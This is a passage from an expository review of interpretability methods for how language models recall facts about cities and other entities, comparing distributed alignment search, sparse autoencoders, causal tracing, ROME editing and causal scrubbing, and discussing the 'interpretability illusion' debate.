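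Even the country features that DAS found do not fit a chain. Under a chain, swapping the country could change the continent, language and time zone, but should not change the latitude or longitude. Isolation should then stay at about 40% or higher, apart from the few prompts that the network gets wrong anyway. It fell to 30%, so the swap must also have changed the coordinates in some cases. The features that DAS labelled as the country evidently held something closer to the city's identity.

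Alternatively, the attributes may be separate and the methods miss it. The agreement between the five methods is limited evidence against this, because all of them look for neurons or linear directions in a single vector at the last token of the name. If Llama 2 7B spreads the language over several tokens or encodes it non-linearly, they would all fail in the same way. HyperDAS, which can choose other tokens, raised both Cause and Isolation for cities in Llama 3 8B, so at least some of the entanglement that MDAS finds comes from the method. A non-linear map might separate more, although a sufficiently flexible map can also succeed for the wrong reasons.

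Latitude and longitude support this second reading better, because a chain cannot explain why they are linked. Linear probes could recover the longitude of only 13% of new cities, an even lower share than for latitude. The network may recall coordinates city by city, with no general direction for north and south that a linear method could find. Changing the latitude would then require changing the city, which would also change the longitude.

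I think the network's own structure is the more likely reason that country and language are hard to separate, since the same methods separate continent well at the same token, but the evidence doesn't settle it. It would be more informative to score a country swap against the chain's predictions, using pairs such as Aarau and Geneva that share a country but not a language, than to score another method against separate attributes.

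### Separation grows with depth

In Llama 2 7B, Isolation for country rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16. Part of this rise could come from the swap losing its influence, which happens once the relevant information has moved from the city's vector to later tokens. That can't explain all of it, because the Disentangle score also peaked at layer 16, so Cause must have fallen by less than Isolation rose, if it fell at all.

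A chain in which the network computes the continent from the country would produce the same trend. Swapping the country before that step would change the continent too, but a later swap would leave it unchanged because the continent is already in the vector. The trend also fits Geva and colleagues' account of how attributes gather at the subject's last token.

Results differed in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model from 2019. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested the country and continent attributes of cities. DAS scored about 95% throughout the first seven layers and then declined, with no gradual separation of the two attributes. Chaudhary and Geiger attribute the decline to knowledge moving away from the city's token.

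A difference between the two tests could explain this. GPT-2 small recalled facts about so few cities that only 40 with single-token names remained, and the researchers used the same 40 for training and testing. Huang and colleagues tested on new cities, where features from the early layers failed. Part of what increases with depth in Llama may therefore be how well the features generalize. In an early layer, a method may find directions that separate the attributes of the cities it was trained on, but it may find directions that work for other cities only in a later layer. It may also take a few layers for the last token of a longer name to represent the whole name.

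### Sparse autoencoders

In RAVEL, sparse autoencoders scored no better at separating attributes than leaving the network unchanged, even though researchers train them in the hope that each feature will correspond to one concept. For unseen cities, the features chosen for language had a Cause score of 5% and an Isolation score of 92%, so swapping them had almost no effect. The features chosen for country scored 70% and 40%, so swapping them changed much else besides the country.

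That test put the autoencoders at a disadvantage, because a classifier picked the features without trying any swaps. Chaudhary and Geiger instead trained a mask on swaps to choose among the features of four public autoencoders for GPT-2 small. They compared these features with neurons chosen the same way and with DAS. The table gives results at layer 1 for DAS, the neurons and the best autoencoder, which OpenAI trained.

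| Features | Country swap: country changes | Country swap: continent stays | Continent swap: continent changes | Continent swap: country stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94% | 93% | 94% | 99% |
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 48% | 97% |
| OpenAI autoencoder | 95% | 51% | 49% | 97% |

The neurons and the OpenAI autoencoder both average a little over 70%, and Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that this autoencoder does as well as the neurons but no better. Judging by their figures, neither seems to have separated the two attributes to any useful degree. To change the country, the mask copied 89% of the neurons, which is close to replacing the whole city. To change the continent, it copied 12%, which may be close to changing nothing. Replacing the whole city in the first case and changing nothing in the second would get every question about the country right, and would get the continent right whenever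 the two cities share one. If slightly under half of the pairs shared a continent, which is plausible with only 40 cities, these crude methods would also score over 70%.

The other three autoencoders scored between 43% and 59% at this layer, partly because they damaged the vector. When the researchers passed vectors through one of these three without swapping anything, GPT-2 small kept only about half of its knowledge of the cities, compared with 95% with the OpenAI autoencoder.

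Mueller and colleagues removed this second handicap by adding the reconstruction error back after each swap. The autoencoders still did not beat the neurons overall. In Gemma-2-2B they were one point ahead for continent and language but nine points behind for country, and in Llama 3.1 8B they were two to eight points behind on all three attributes. Across all of MIB's tasks, the researchers rank autoencoder features below every method except the full vector, but on cities these features mostly did slightly better than principal components.

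The design of the autoencoder matters too. For *SAEBench* (2025), researchers trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and ran RAVEL's test on those for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The original design did worst, and the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together in a hierarchy, did best. Less sparse autoencoders also separated attributes better, with the best results above 400 active features per token, although the usual target is 20 to 200. The researchers suggest this is because strong sparsity forces several concepts into one feature.

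Sparsity can cause another problem, called feature absorption. Every city in India is in Asia, so a feature for India makes a separate feature for Asia redundant on Indian cities. An autoencoder can therefore use fewer active features by learning one for India and another for "Asia except India". Swapping the Asia feature might then work with Tokyo as the source but fail with Pilibhit, an Indian city, even if the network represents the continent the same way for both. The researchers measured absorption on the first letters of words, not on continents, but the Matryoshka design avoided it best and also scored best on RAVEL, as one would expect if absorption were part of the problem.

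A linear subspace and a mask trained together on the same task reached 87%, which serves as an upper reference point. This figure isn't directly comparable with the DAS scores in MIB, because it also averages in results for laureates' gender, field and country of birth, covers only the 500 entities that the model knew best, and comes from ten passes over the training data instead of one.

### Predicting when the model will be wrong

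A set of features that passes a swap test would be more convincing if it also predicted something that nobody had trained it to predict. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried this on five tasks, including RAVEL's question about the country of a city. They wanted to know whether features for the country could reveal which of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were wrong, without looking up the right ones. Their method, counterfactual simulation, works like this:

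1. Use DAS to find features for the country at the last token of the city's name, training only on prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record its answer, for example "France".
3. Copy the country features from this run into runs on several other prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Measure how strongly the model now favours "France" on those prompts too. The more strongly it does, the more likely the original answer is to be right.

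Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On ordinary prompts, which gave one example city with its country before asking about another, the model was right 90% of the time. Counterfactual simulation scored up to 0.924 on these prompts, compared with 0.836 for the probability the model gave to its answer.

In the harder test, the researchers kept the question the same but changed the prompt, giving two example cities from one country before asking about a city in another. The table shows results for four of the seven countries they tried, using the best of four confidence measures.

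| Country of both examples | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

Confidence works just as well when the examples do little harm, but much worse when they mislead the model. (Another table in the paper gives the accuracy for Suriname as 78%.) Confidence probably gets worse because the model sometimes repeats "Suriname" with high confidence while its vector for the city still holds the right country. Copying that vector's features into another prompt produces a different answer, and the mismatch reveals the error.

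The swap test also helped choose where to put a probe. On the Suriname examples, a probe trained to recognise correct answers scored 0.917 on the country features, 0.858 on the last token of the prompt and 0.837 on features outside the aligned subspace. A simpler method, which only checked how clearly the features matched one known country, scored 0.652.

These results are good evidence that the features carry information about the country that the model uses across different prompts. The researchers trained the features only to change the country, so the results aren't evidence that the model represents the country separately from the language. A subspace holding the city's whole identity might predict errors equally well. The researchers also didn't compare their method with asking the model about the same city again in an ordinary prompt, which might catch many of the same errors.

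Across layers and subspace sizes, higher interchange intervention accuracy generally went with better prediction of the model's errors, until accuracy neared 100%. Some features from early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest that when two alignments have similar accuracy, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts errors.

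## How the test compares with ad hoc patching

Most of what researchers believe about where language models recall facts comes from ad hoc patching, in which they replaced activations and observed the output without first writing a causal model that predicts the result of every swap. The operation is often the same as in an interchange intervention. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, treat "activation patching", "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as names for one technique, while Mueller and colleagues reserve "interchange intervention" for swaps that use values from another prompt. The two methods differ in what the researcher predicts beforehand and which controls accompany the swap.

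### Causal tracing and attention knockout

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known form of ad hoc patching for facts, causal tracing. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the network reads "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researcher saves every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the network reads the same prompt, but the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that first represent the tokens of "The Space Needle". The network can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
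3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but sets one activation back to its clean value, then lets the remaining layers run as usual.

The activation's indirect effect is the probability it recovers:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where restoration helps most.

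Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 points lost. They had expected strong effects at the prompt's final token, just before the answer, but the effect at the subject's last token was a new finding.

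They then asked which components were responsible. Restoring the output of a single MLP layer did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for the MLPs and 1.6 for attention. They also restored a vector while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. The answer must therefore depend on what the MLPs in between compute.

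"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded from causal tracing that middle MLP layers recall stored properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. It also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. The pattern is an average, and some facts don't fit it. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive activations were at "Windows", and the model's recall of where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters did not depend on "Electric".

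Geva and colleagues based their three-step account of recall on attention knockout, which blocks connections between tokens to find where information travels, whereas causal tracing restores values to find where information is. The researcher sets the attention scores from the final token to the subject to minus infinity in several neighbouring layers, so that the final token receives nothing from the subject in those layers. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%, and this drop came in earlier layers than the drop from blocking the subject.

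Causal tracing is still in use. Choe and colleagues used it in their 2025 comparison of 17 models, and Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, applied it to SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 that also accepts speech. With written prompts, the traces looked nearly identical to those of the original Llama 2. When a speech synthesiser read the prompts aloud, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, but still visible around the subject. Modica and colleagues conclude that the recall mechanism carries over only partially. However, the weaker effects are ambiguous because a spoken word probably takes up several speech tokens, so restoring one activation may bring back less of the name than it does in text.

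### One question, three methods

Suppose a researcher wants to know where a network holds the continent of Paris.

With causal tracing, the researcher adds noise to "Paris" in "Paris is in the continent of" and restores the vector at its last token in one layer, such as layer 16. If "Europe" comes back, the vector carries enough information about Paris to produce the answer. But restoring a vector from an early layer would also bring back "Europe", even if the vector held only the identity of the word, because later layers could look up the continent from there. This is because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a restored activation comes from a run in which all the earlier layers processed the clean prompt, so it includes the results of their processing. Also, because there are only six possible continents, a network that cannot read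 the city's name may still guess "Europe", which leaves little for the restoration to recover.

With a full-vector patch, the researcher replaces the vector at "Paris" with the one from "Tokyo is a large city". If the model then answers "Asia", that is better evidence than recovering "Europe", because a merely damaged network would be unlikely to answer "Asia" reliably. The Tokyo vector must contain something that determines the continent, but that could still be the city's identity, its country or a separate continent variable.

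An aligned interchange intervention copies only the features the researcher paired with the continent, and the high-level model predicts the answers to all three questions.

| Method | Result | What it licenses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | "Europe" returns | The site carries enough about Paris for this answer | Whether it holds the continent or only the city |
| Full-vector patch | "Asia" | The site carries something that decides the continent | Whether the continent is separate from the rest of the city |
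| Aligned swap | "Asia", "France", "French" | The chosen features change the continent and leave the country and language alone | Attributes and cities outside the test |
| Aligned swap | "Asia", "Japan", "Japanese" | The chosen features carry more than the continent | Whether other features would separate it |
| Aligned swap | "Europe", "France", "French" | Swapping these features is not enough to change the continent | Whether other features or tokens matter |

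Causal tracing and the full-vector patch can show that a site matters for the answer, but not whether it represents just the continent or the whole city, because neither method checks an attribute that should stay fixed. Adding such a check is easy, but it is informative only if the researcher can swap less than the whole vector. A full-vector patch that changes the continent will also change "French" to "Japanese", which is why these patches score close to a useless swap on the benchmarks.

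### Point by point

| | Causal tracing | Full-vector patch | Aligned interchange intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction fixed in advance | None needed | Often the source city's answer | An answer for every pair, including those that should not change |
| Values the network really takes | Real activation, noisy surroundings | Real activation from another prompt | Real feature values, in a new combination |
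| Choices that affect the result | Noise, metric, number of layers restored | Pair of prompts, metric | Pairs of prompts, training, size of the feature set |
| Side effects | Not checked | Not checked | Isolation score |
| New entities | Nothing to fit, so no overfitting | Nothing to fit, so no overfitting | Needs cities held out of training |
| Cost | Many runs for a full map | Lowest | Training at every candidate site |
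| Hypothesis needed | Which words matter | Which difference between prompts matters | A full high-level model and an alignment |

Full-vector patching has an advantage over the aligned test because it inserts a vector that the network itself produced. An aligned swap puts Tokyo's continent into a vector that otherwise represents Paris, a combination that perhaps no prompt would produce.

Zhang and Nanda repeated Meng and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2 XL but replaced the subject with another one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise. The clear peak that noise had produced around layer 16 almost disappeared. Across the settings they tried, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with replacement. They don't claim that the noise results are an illusion, and for some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak. Their evidence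 on facts is limited to 145 pairs of prompts, on which the model was right only 49% of the time.

Noise probably matters because it puts the network into states that never occur in normal use. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink. Some attention heads at the final token normally put 58% of their attention on the right name. With noise on the repeated name, they split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the heads that direct this attention recovered all of the network's preference for the right name after a name swap, but only about half after noise was added.

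The amount of noise matters too. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token vectors. With noise of one standard deviation, the total effect became too small to trace, but other kinds of strong noise still produced usable traces.

The two-number network shows how noise can mislead about individual neurons. The network represents Paris as (3, 1). It answers "Europe" if the sum is below 4.95 and "French" if the first number is larger than the second. If noise changes Paris to (6, 1.2), the answer becomes "Asia", and restoring only the first number brings back "Europe". If noise changes it to (3.2, 5), restoring only the second number does so. Averaging over many noise samples would make both neurons look responsible for the continent, though neither is a continent feature. In the second case, restoring the number also changes "Japanese" back to "French",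 but a prompt that asks only about the continent doesn't reveal this.

Meng and colleagues used the probability of the right answer as their metric. Zhang and Nanda compared it with the logit difference, which is the network's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the other subject's answer. They restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, and divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens.

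| Corruption | Metric | Last token relative to middle tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | Probability | 4.33 |
| Another subject | Logit difference | 1.22 |
| Noise | Probability | 1.74 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 0.77 |

Depending on these two choices, the last token matters either over four times as much as the middle tokens or somewhat less. The result also depends on whether several layers are restored together or one by one. With noise and probability, as in the original experiment, restoring them together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. The layers may do something jointly that none does alone, so the peak measures the effect of the group rather than of the layer at its centre.

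Interchange intervention accuracy avoids some of these choices by counting only whether the predicted answer appears. It also discards information, because a swap that raises the probability of "Asia" from 1% to 40% may still count as a failure.

Every method that copies values between prompts finds only what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that handle the landmark and recall its location. Copying from an Italian translation finds where the network represents the language of the prompt, and copying between "in the city of" and "in the country of" finds what selects the attribute. These methods miss any component that does the same thing on both prompts, even if the answer depends on it. The aligned test has the same limitation, but the researcher has to write down what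 differs in order to build its high-level model. Mueller and colleagues also fix in advance which source prompt goes with which base prompt, since this choice largely defines the task.

Suppose the answer needs two components together. Restoring either one alone in a corrupted run does nothing, while spoiling either one in a clean run ruins the answer. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the answer back, and spoiling one makes no difference. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore warn that the two directions of patching are not symmetric. Networks also compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed.

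This matters for fact recall because different sets of layers can usually recall the same fact, as Hochman and colleagues found. That redundancy can make an aligned swap fail too.

Causal tracing has no trained parts, so it can't overfit to a list of cities, but its averages can hide how much facts differ from each other. DAS does have trained parts, so the aligned test needs held-out cities. If it passes on them, the researcher learns that one fixed set of features works for cities that weren't used to find it, which a trace can't show.

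**Cost.** The speeds that Huang and colleagues reported for Llama 2 7B allow a rough comparison for 1,000 prompts:

| Procedure | Time on one graphics processor |
|---|---|
| Full-vector patches at one token, all 32 layers | 11 minutes |
| Causal tracing at one token, all 32 layers, ten samples of noise | 1.8 hours |
| Causal tracing at all tokens of a ten-token prompt | 18 hours |
| DAS for one attribute, 32 layers and two tokens, 30,000 training examples per site | 27 hours |

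Patching whole vectors takes less compute than training features, so it makes sense to patch first and train only at layers where the patch still changes the answer. The layer where patching has the strongest effect is not necessarily the best one for training, since attributes in Llama 2 7B became easier to separate in later layers.

Ad hoc patching takes a lot of compute when researchers patch individual connections between components, because each connection needs its own run. Mueller and colleagues could measure these effects exactly only for their smaller models. For the others they used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients but is often inaccurate.

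### Causal tracing does not predict where editing works

Meng and colleagues supported their conclusion by editing facts. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model places, for example, the Space Needle in Paris. They chose the layer from averaged traces, which seems reasonable because, if a layer stores a fact, that layer should be the place to change it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly, measured the tracing effect at each layer, and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. They scored each edit mainly by how far it moved the probability of the new answer towards 100%. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers.

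They also measured how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained:

| Predictor | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures are less decisive than they look. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. That left hardly any variation for the tracing effect to explain, and much of the 94.7% presumably reflects the poor results at the last layer.

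Hase and colleagues' further experiments, which tried four editing methods and several other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, are more convincing. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more for the tracing effect to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest in a task that copied the set-up of causal tracing, where the edit had to produce the right answer despite noise on the subject. Results were similar with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a method that sets activations to zero.

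ROME and a related method usually edit layers 4 to 9. Many facts had their strongest traces outside those layers, but editing within them still worked, perhaps because a change in one layer can override what others contribute. Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing and editing answer different questions. If so, an edit's success or failure neither confirms nor refutes a trace. Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token, which is also the best token for ROME to edit on average.

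This result probably applies to aligned interchange interventions too, because they also act on activations. A high score at layer 16 shows where a researcher can swap the continent while the network runs, but it does not show which weights store the fact that Paris is in Europe.

### What ad hoc patching does better

An aligned test requires a hypothesis about what the network computes and where. Ad hoc patching can supply one. For example, Huang and colleagues could limit their swaps to the last token of the city's name because of what Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues had found there.

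Ad hoc patching can also find things that nobody thought to include in a hypothesis. Besides the early site in GPT-2 XL, it has revealed attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the right name. A researcher writing a high-level model of how the network gets the right answer would be unlikely to include a variable for components that work against that answer. Such components might lower the interchange intervention accuracy, but the accuracy alone would not show where they are.

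Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, used to find hypotheses, from confirmatory patching, used to check them, and recommend different prompts for each. Exploration works best with pairs of prompts that differ in one small respect, since a large effect then has few possible explanations. Confirmation needs prompts that vary every factor in the hypothesis. For city facts, one could start by swapping Paris and Tokyo in a single template and finish with hundreds of cities, several attributes and unfamiliar wordings.

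### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which dates from 2022, is another way to test an explicit hypothesis by swapping activations. Heimersheim and Nanda name it as a well-known example of confirmatory patching. As in causal abstraction, the researcher writes the hypothesis as a small computational graph and pairs its variables with parts of the network. Unlike causal abstraction, causal scrubbing in its published form uses only swaps that leave every value in the hypothesis unchanged, so the researcher always predicts that the network's behaviour will stay the same.

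Suppose the hypothesis is that the network uses only certain continent features at "Paris", and nothing else at that site, to answer the continent question. An interchange intervention would copy those features from Tokyo and predict "Asia". Causal scrubbing would copy them from Brussels, which is also in Europe, and copy all the other features at the site from any city, perhaps Tokyo. The answer should still be "Europe". If it changes to "Asia", the features assumed to be irrelevant affect the answer. Copying only the continent features from Brussels would reveal very little, but causal scrubbing makes that swap useful by also replacing the other features.

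Causal scrubbing also separates the paths through the network. If the vector at "Paris" influences the answer along two paths, the procedure copies the vector for each path, and the copies can receive values from different cities. Researchers can therefore test the claim that a component matters for one later component but not for another. An ordinary interchange intervention changes the vector for all later layers at once.

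Under the restriction on swaps, a hypothesis that every detail of the input matters at every step passes causal scrubbing automatically, because no permitted swap changes anything. The hypothesis that the vector at "Paris" carries the whole identity of the city comes close to this, since the vector can be replaced only with vectors for Paris from other prompts. Passing is therefore meaningful only if the hypothesis implies that many details are irrelevant.

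Causal scrubbing is also scored more leniently than interchange intervention accuracy. It compares the network's average performance with and without the swaps, so an improvement on some prompts can cancel damage on others, whereas interchange intervention accuracy checks each answer against the prediction for that case. Both measure only the network's output.

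## When a swap changes the answer by a route the model does not normally use

Interchange intervention accuracy depends only on the model's answers, so a swap counts as a success however it changes the answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that some successful swaps work by switching on a part of the network that plays no role in its ordinary answers. A researcher could then mistake that part for the place where the network stores the continent. If the swap leaves the other attributes unchanged, the Isolation score won't reveal the mistake either.

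### A direction with two unrelated parts

Suppose the activation at some site consists of two numbers, (1, 0) for Tokyo and (−1, 0) for Paris. The first number has no effect on later layers. A positive second number pushes the answer towards "Asia", and a negative one pushes it towards "Europe". The second number is 0 for every city, so this site contributes nothing to the answer, and the network must get the continent from somewhere else.

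Now swap the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ from Tokyo into Paris. Tokyo's coordinate along it is $1/\sqrt2$ and Paris's is $-1/\sqrt2$, a difference of $\sqrt2$. The swap therefore adds $\sqrt2 \times (1,1)/\sqrt2 = (1,1)$ to Paris's vector:

$$(-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)$$

The second number is now 1, which no city produces, and it pushes the answer towards "Asia".

| What the researcher copies from Tokyo into Paris | New vector | Push towards "Asia" |
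|---|---|---|
| first number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| full vector | (1, 0) | 0 |
| direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | (0, 1) | 1 |

This happens because a swap measures a difference along its direction and then adds that difference back along the same direction. Here the difference between the cities comes from the first number, but part of the resulting change goes into the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first axis causally disconnected, because changing its value doesn't affect the output, and the second dormant, because it could affect the output but hardly varies between prompts. If the direction lies at an angle $\alpha$ from the first axis, the second number changes by $2\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45°. A search optimised to change answers, such as DAS, will therefore tend towards an equal mixture of the two axes.

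The hidden layer of an MLP is a likely place for this. An MLP expands the vector it receives, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_{out}$ that shrinks it again. In GPT-2 small, $W_{out}$ turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it sends at least 2,304 independent directions to zero. All the directions it sends to zero make up its null space, and the directions at right angles to all of them make up its row space.

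Information about the city enters the MLP from the residual stream, and some of it ends up in the null space. $W_{out}$ can also write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one later layers read for the continent. Both conditions therefore hold even if the MLP does nothing with continents. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it.

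### The test on names

Their most detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 small and the sentences in which John gives Mary a drink. At the final token, they used DAS to learn a single direction for whether the repeated name comes first or second, then tested it on new names and a new sentence template. They did this once in the hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP, which an earlier study had found unimportant for this task, and once in the residual stream after layer 8.

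The table shows how much each swap reduced the network's preference for the right name, and how often it changed the answer. A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the network preferred the wrong name after the swap.

| What the researcher swaps | MLP: preference lost | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: preference lost | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
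| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Full vector | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later component, so the "null space" there means the directions that do not affect three particular attention heads. The earlier study identified these heads as the ones that use the position to pick a name.

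The MLP direction behaves like the one in the two-number example. Removing its null-space part eliminates most of its effect, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the preference for the right name. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect under the same tests. The MLP direction's effect hardly depends on the MLP's own weights, since the researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing those weights with random ones.

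### The recall experiment in GPT-2 XL

For facts, Makelov and colleagues turned to GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues had traced recall to the middle MLP layers:

1. They took the first 1,000 examples from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset for testing edits, and kept the facts that GPT-2 XL recalled.
2. They paired facts that share a relation, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and sampled five pairs from each relation with at least five facts. This gave 40 pairs across 8 relations.
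3. For each pair, they used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden layer of an MLP, at the last token of the subject. They trained it to favour the source's answer, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" would continue with "Rome".
4. They repeated this at layers throughout the network, and compared the learned direction with its row-space part and with a swap of the whole MLP activation.

Swapping activations along the learned directions very often changed the fact the network gave. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the null-space part, and swapping the whole MLP activation barely changed the network's preference between the two answers. The pattern was weaker for names, where the row-space part kept some effect.

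They also compared each direction with the difference between the two subjects' activations. The null-space part had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with this difference, where 1 means parallel. The row-space part's similarity can therefore be at most about 0.44, so most of the subject information in the swap probably came from directions that $W_{out}$ maps to zero.

A similarity of 0.9 is also close to the highest value we would expect. The null space contains about three quarters of the dimensions, so a vector in a random direction would have about $\sqrt{0.75} = 0.87$ of its length there. The null-space part of each learned direction was therefore nearly a copy of the difference between those two subjects. Such a direction may distinguish the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum without representing anything about locations in general.

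### Why rank-one edits are nearly the same thing

ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method, changes a fact by adding a matrix $ab^\top$ to $W_{out}$. This is a rank-one edit, because it reads one number, $b^\top x$, from the hidden activation $x$ and adds that multiple of a fixed vector $a$ to the output. A swap along a direction $v$ does something very similar:

$$\text{edit adds } (b^\top x)\,a, \qquad \text{swap adds } \big(v^\top x_{source} - v^\top x\big)\,W_{out}v$$

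A researcher can turn any such swap into an edit with exactly the same effect on the MLP's output at that token by setting $a = \big(v^\top(x_{source}-x_{base})\big)W_{out}v$ and picking any $b$ for which $b^\top x_{base} = 1$. In the two-number example, the output is just the second number, so $W_{out} = (0, 1)$. With $a = 1$ and $b = (-1, 0)$, the edited weights are $(-1, 1)$, and Paris's activation $(-1, 0)$ now produces 1, the same as after the swap. The edit gives the first number an effect on the output that it did not have before.

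Unlike a swap, an edit is permanent and applies to every token. Even so, Makelov and colleagues found only negligible differences when they replaced the swaps for their 40 pairs with the matching edits.

An edit can be converted into a swap only approximately. A swap direction must have length one, which limits how much it can add to the output. The researchers therefore allowed $v$ to have any length and replaced $x$ with $x - (v^\top x)v$. They made $W_{out}v$ point along ROME's $a$, then chose the null-space part of $v$ so that $v^\top x$ would be close to $b^\top x$.

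In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this closely matched ROME in its effect on the new answer, the direction it read from, and how much it changed the MLP's overall output. Without the null-space part, it achieved less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability for every edit.

This could explain Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing does not predict where editing works. An edit needs a hidden activation that identifies the subject and an output matrix that can write the new answer, and a layer can provide both even if it did not supply the old fact. The close match also begins above layer 15, where Meng and colleagues' average trace peaked. But the comparison did not check whether related facts changed along with the edited one. An edit is meant to change the network, so it can acceptably create a new route, but its success does not show that the layer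 had stored the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to both the definition and the experiments. Their first objection uses a small network from the original paper. The network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The third number seems to carry the input, since copying it from a run on 5 into a run on 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Makelov and colleagues call the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ illusory, but swapping the component along it between the same two runs gives the hidden numbers (3, 2, 1) and also outputs 5.

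Wu and colleagues apply the null-space test to the third number. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the direction (0, 0, 1) has a null-space part of (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this remainder raises the output only to 1.8, a rise 20% as large as the original. The test would reject the direction that everyone considers genuine.

The 20% depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap for directions of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5. Rescaling therefore makes the loss smaller, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the loss larger.

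This doesn't fix the test. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because its row-space part is parallel to the same vector. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than the genuine direction keeps. The null-space test therefore cannot tell the two directions apart in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, because a rotation of the hidden layer swaps the two directions' roles.

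In general, nothing keeps earlier layers from writing to directions that have no effect on later layers. Activations will vary along those directions, so most faithful features will have some null-space part. Wu and colleagues agree that the effect will be common in MLP layers but consider it a fact about geometry. They would treat a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

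Their objections to the recall experiment are harder to answer. Each direction was trained on one pair of facts and tested on that same pair. Such a test can support only a high-level model that always returns the source's answer, and it would be surprising if no direction fitted that model. They expect the directions to fail on other facts.

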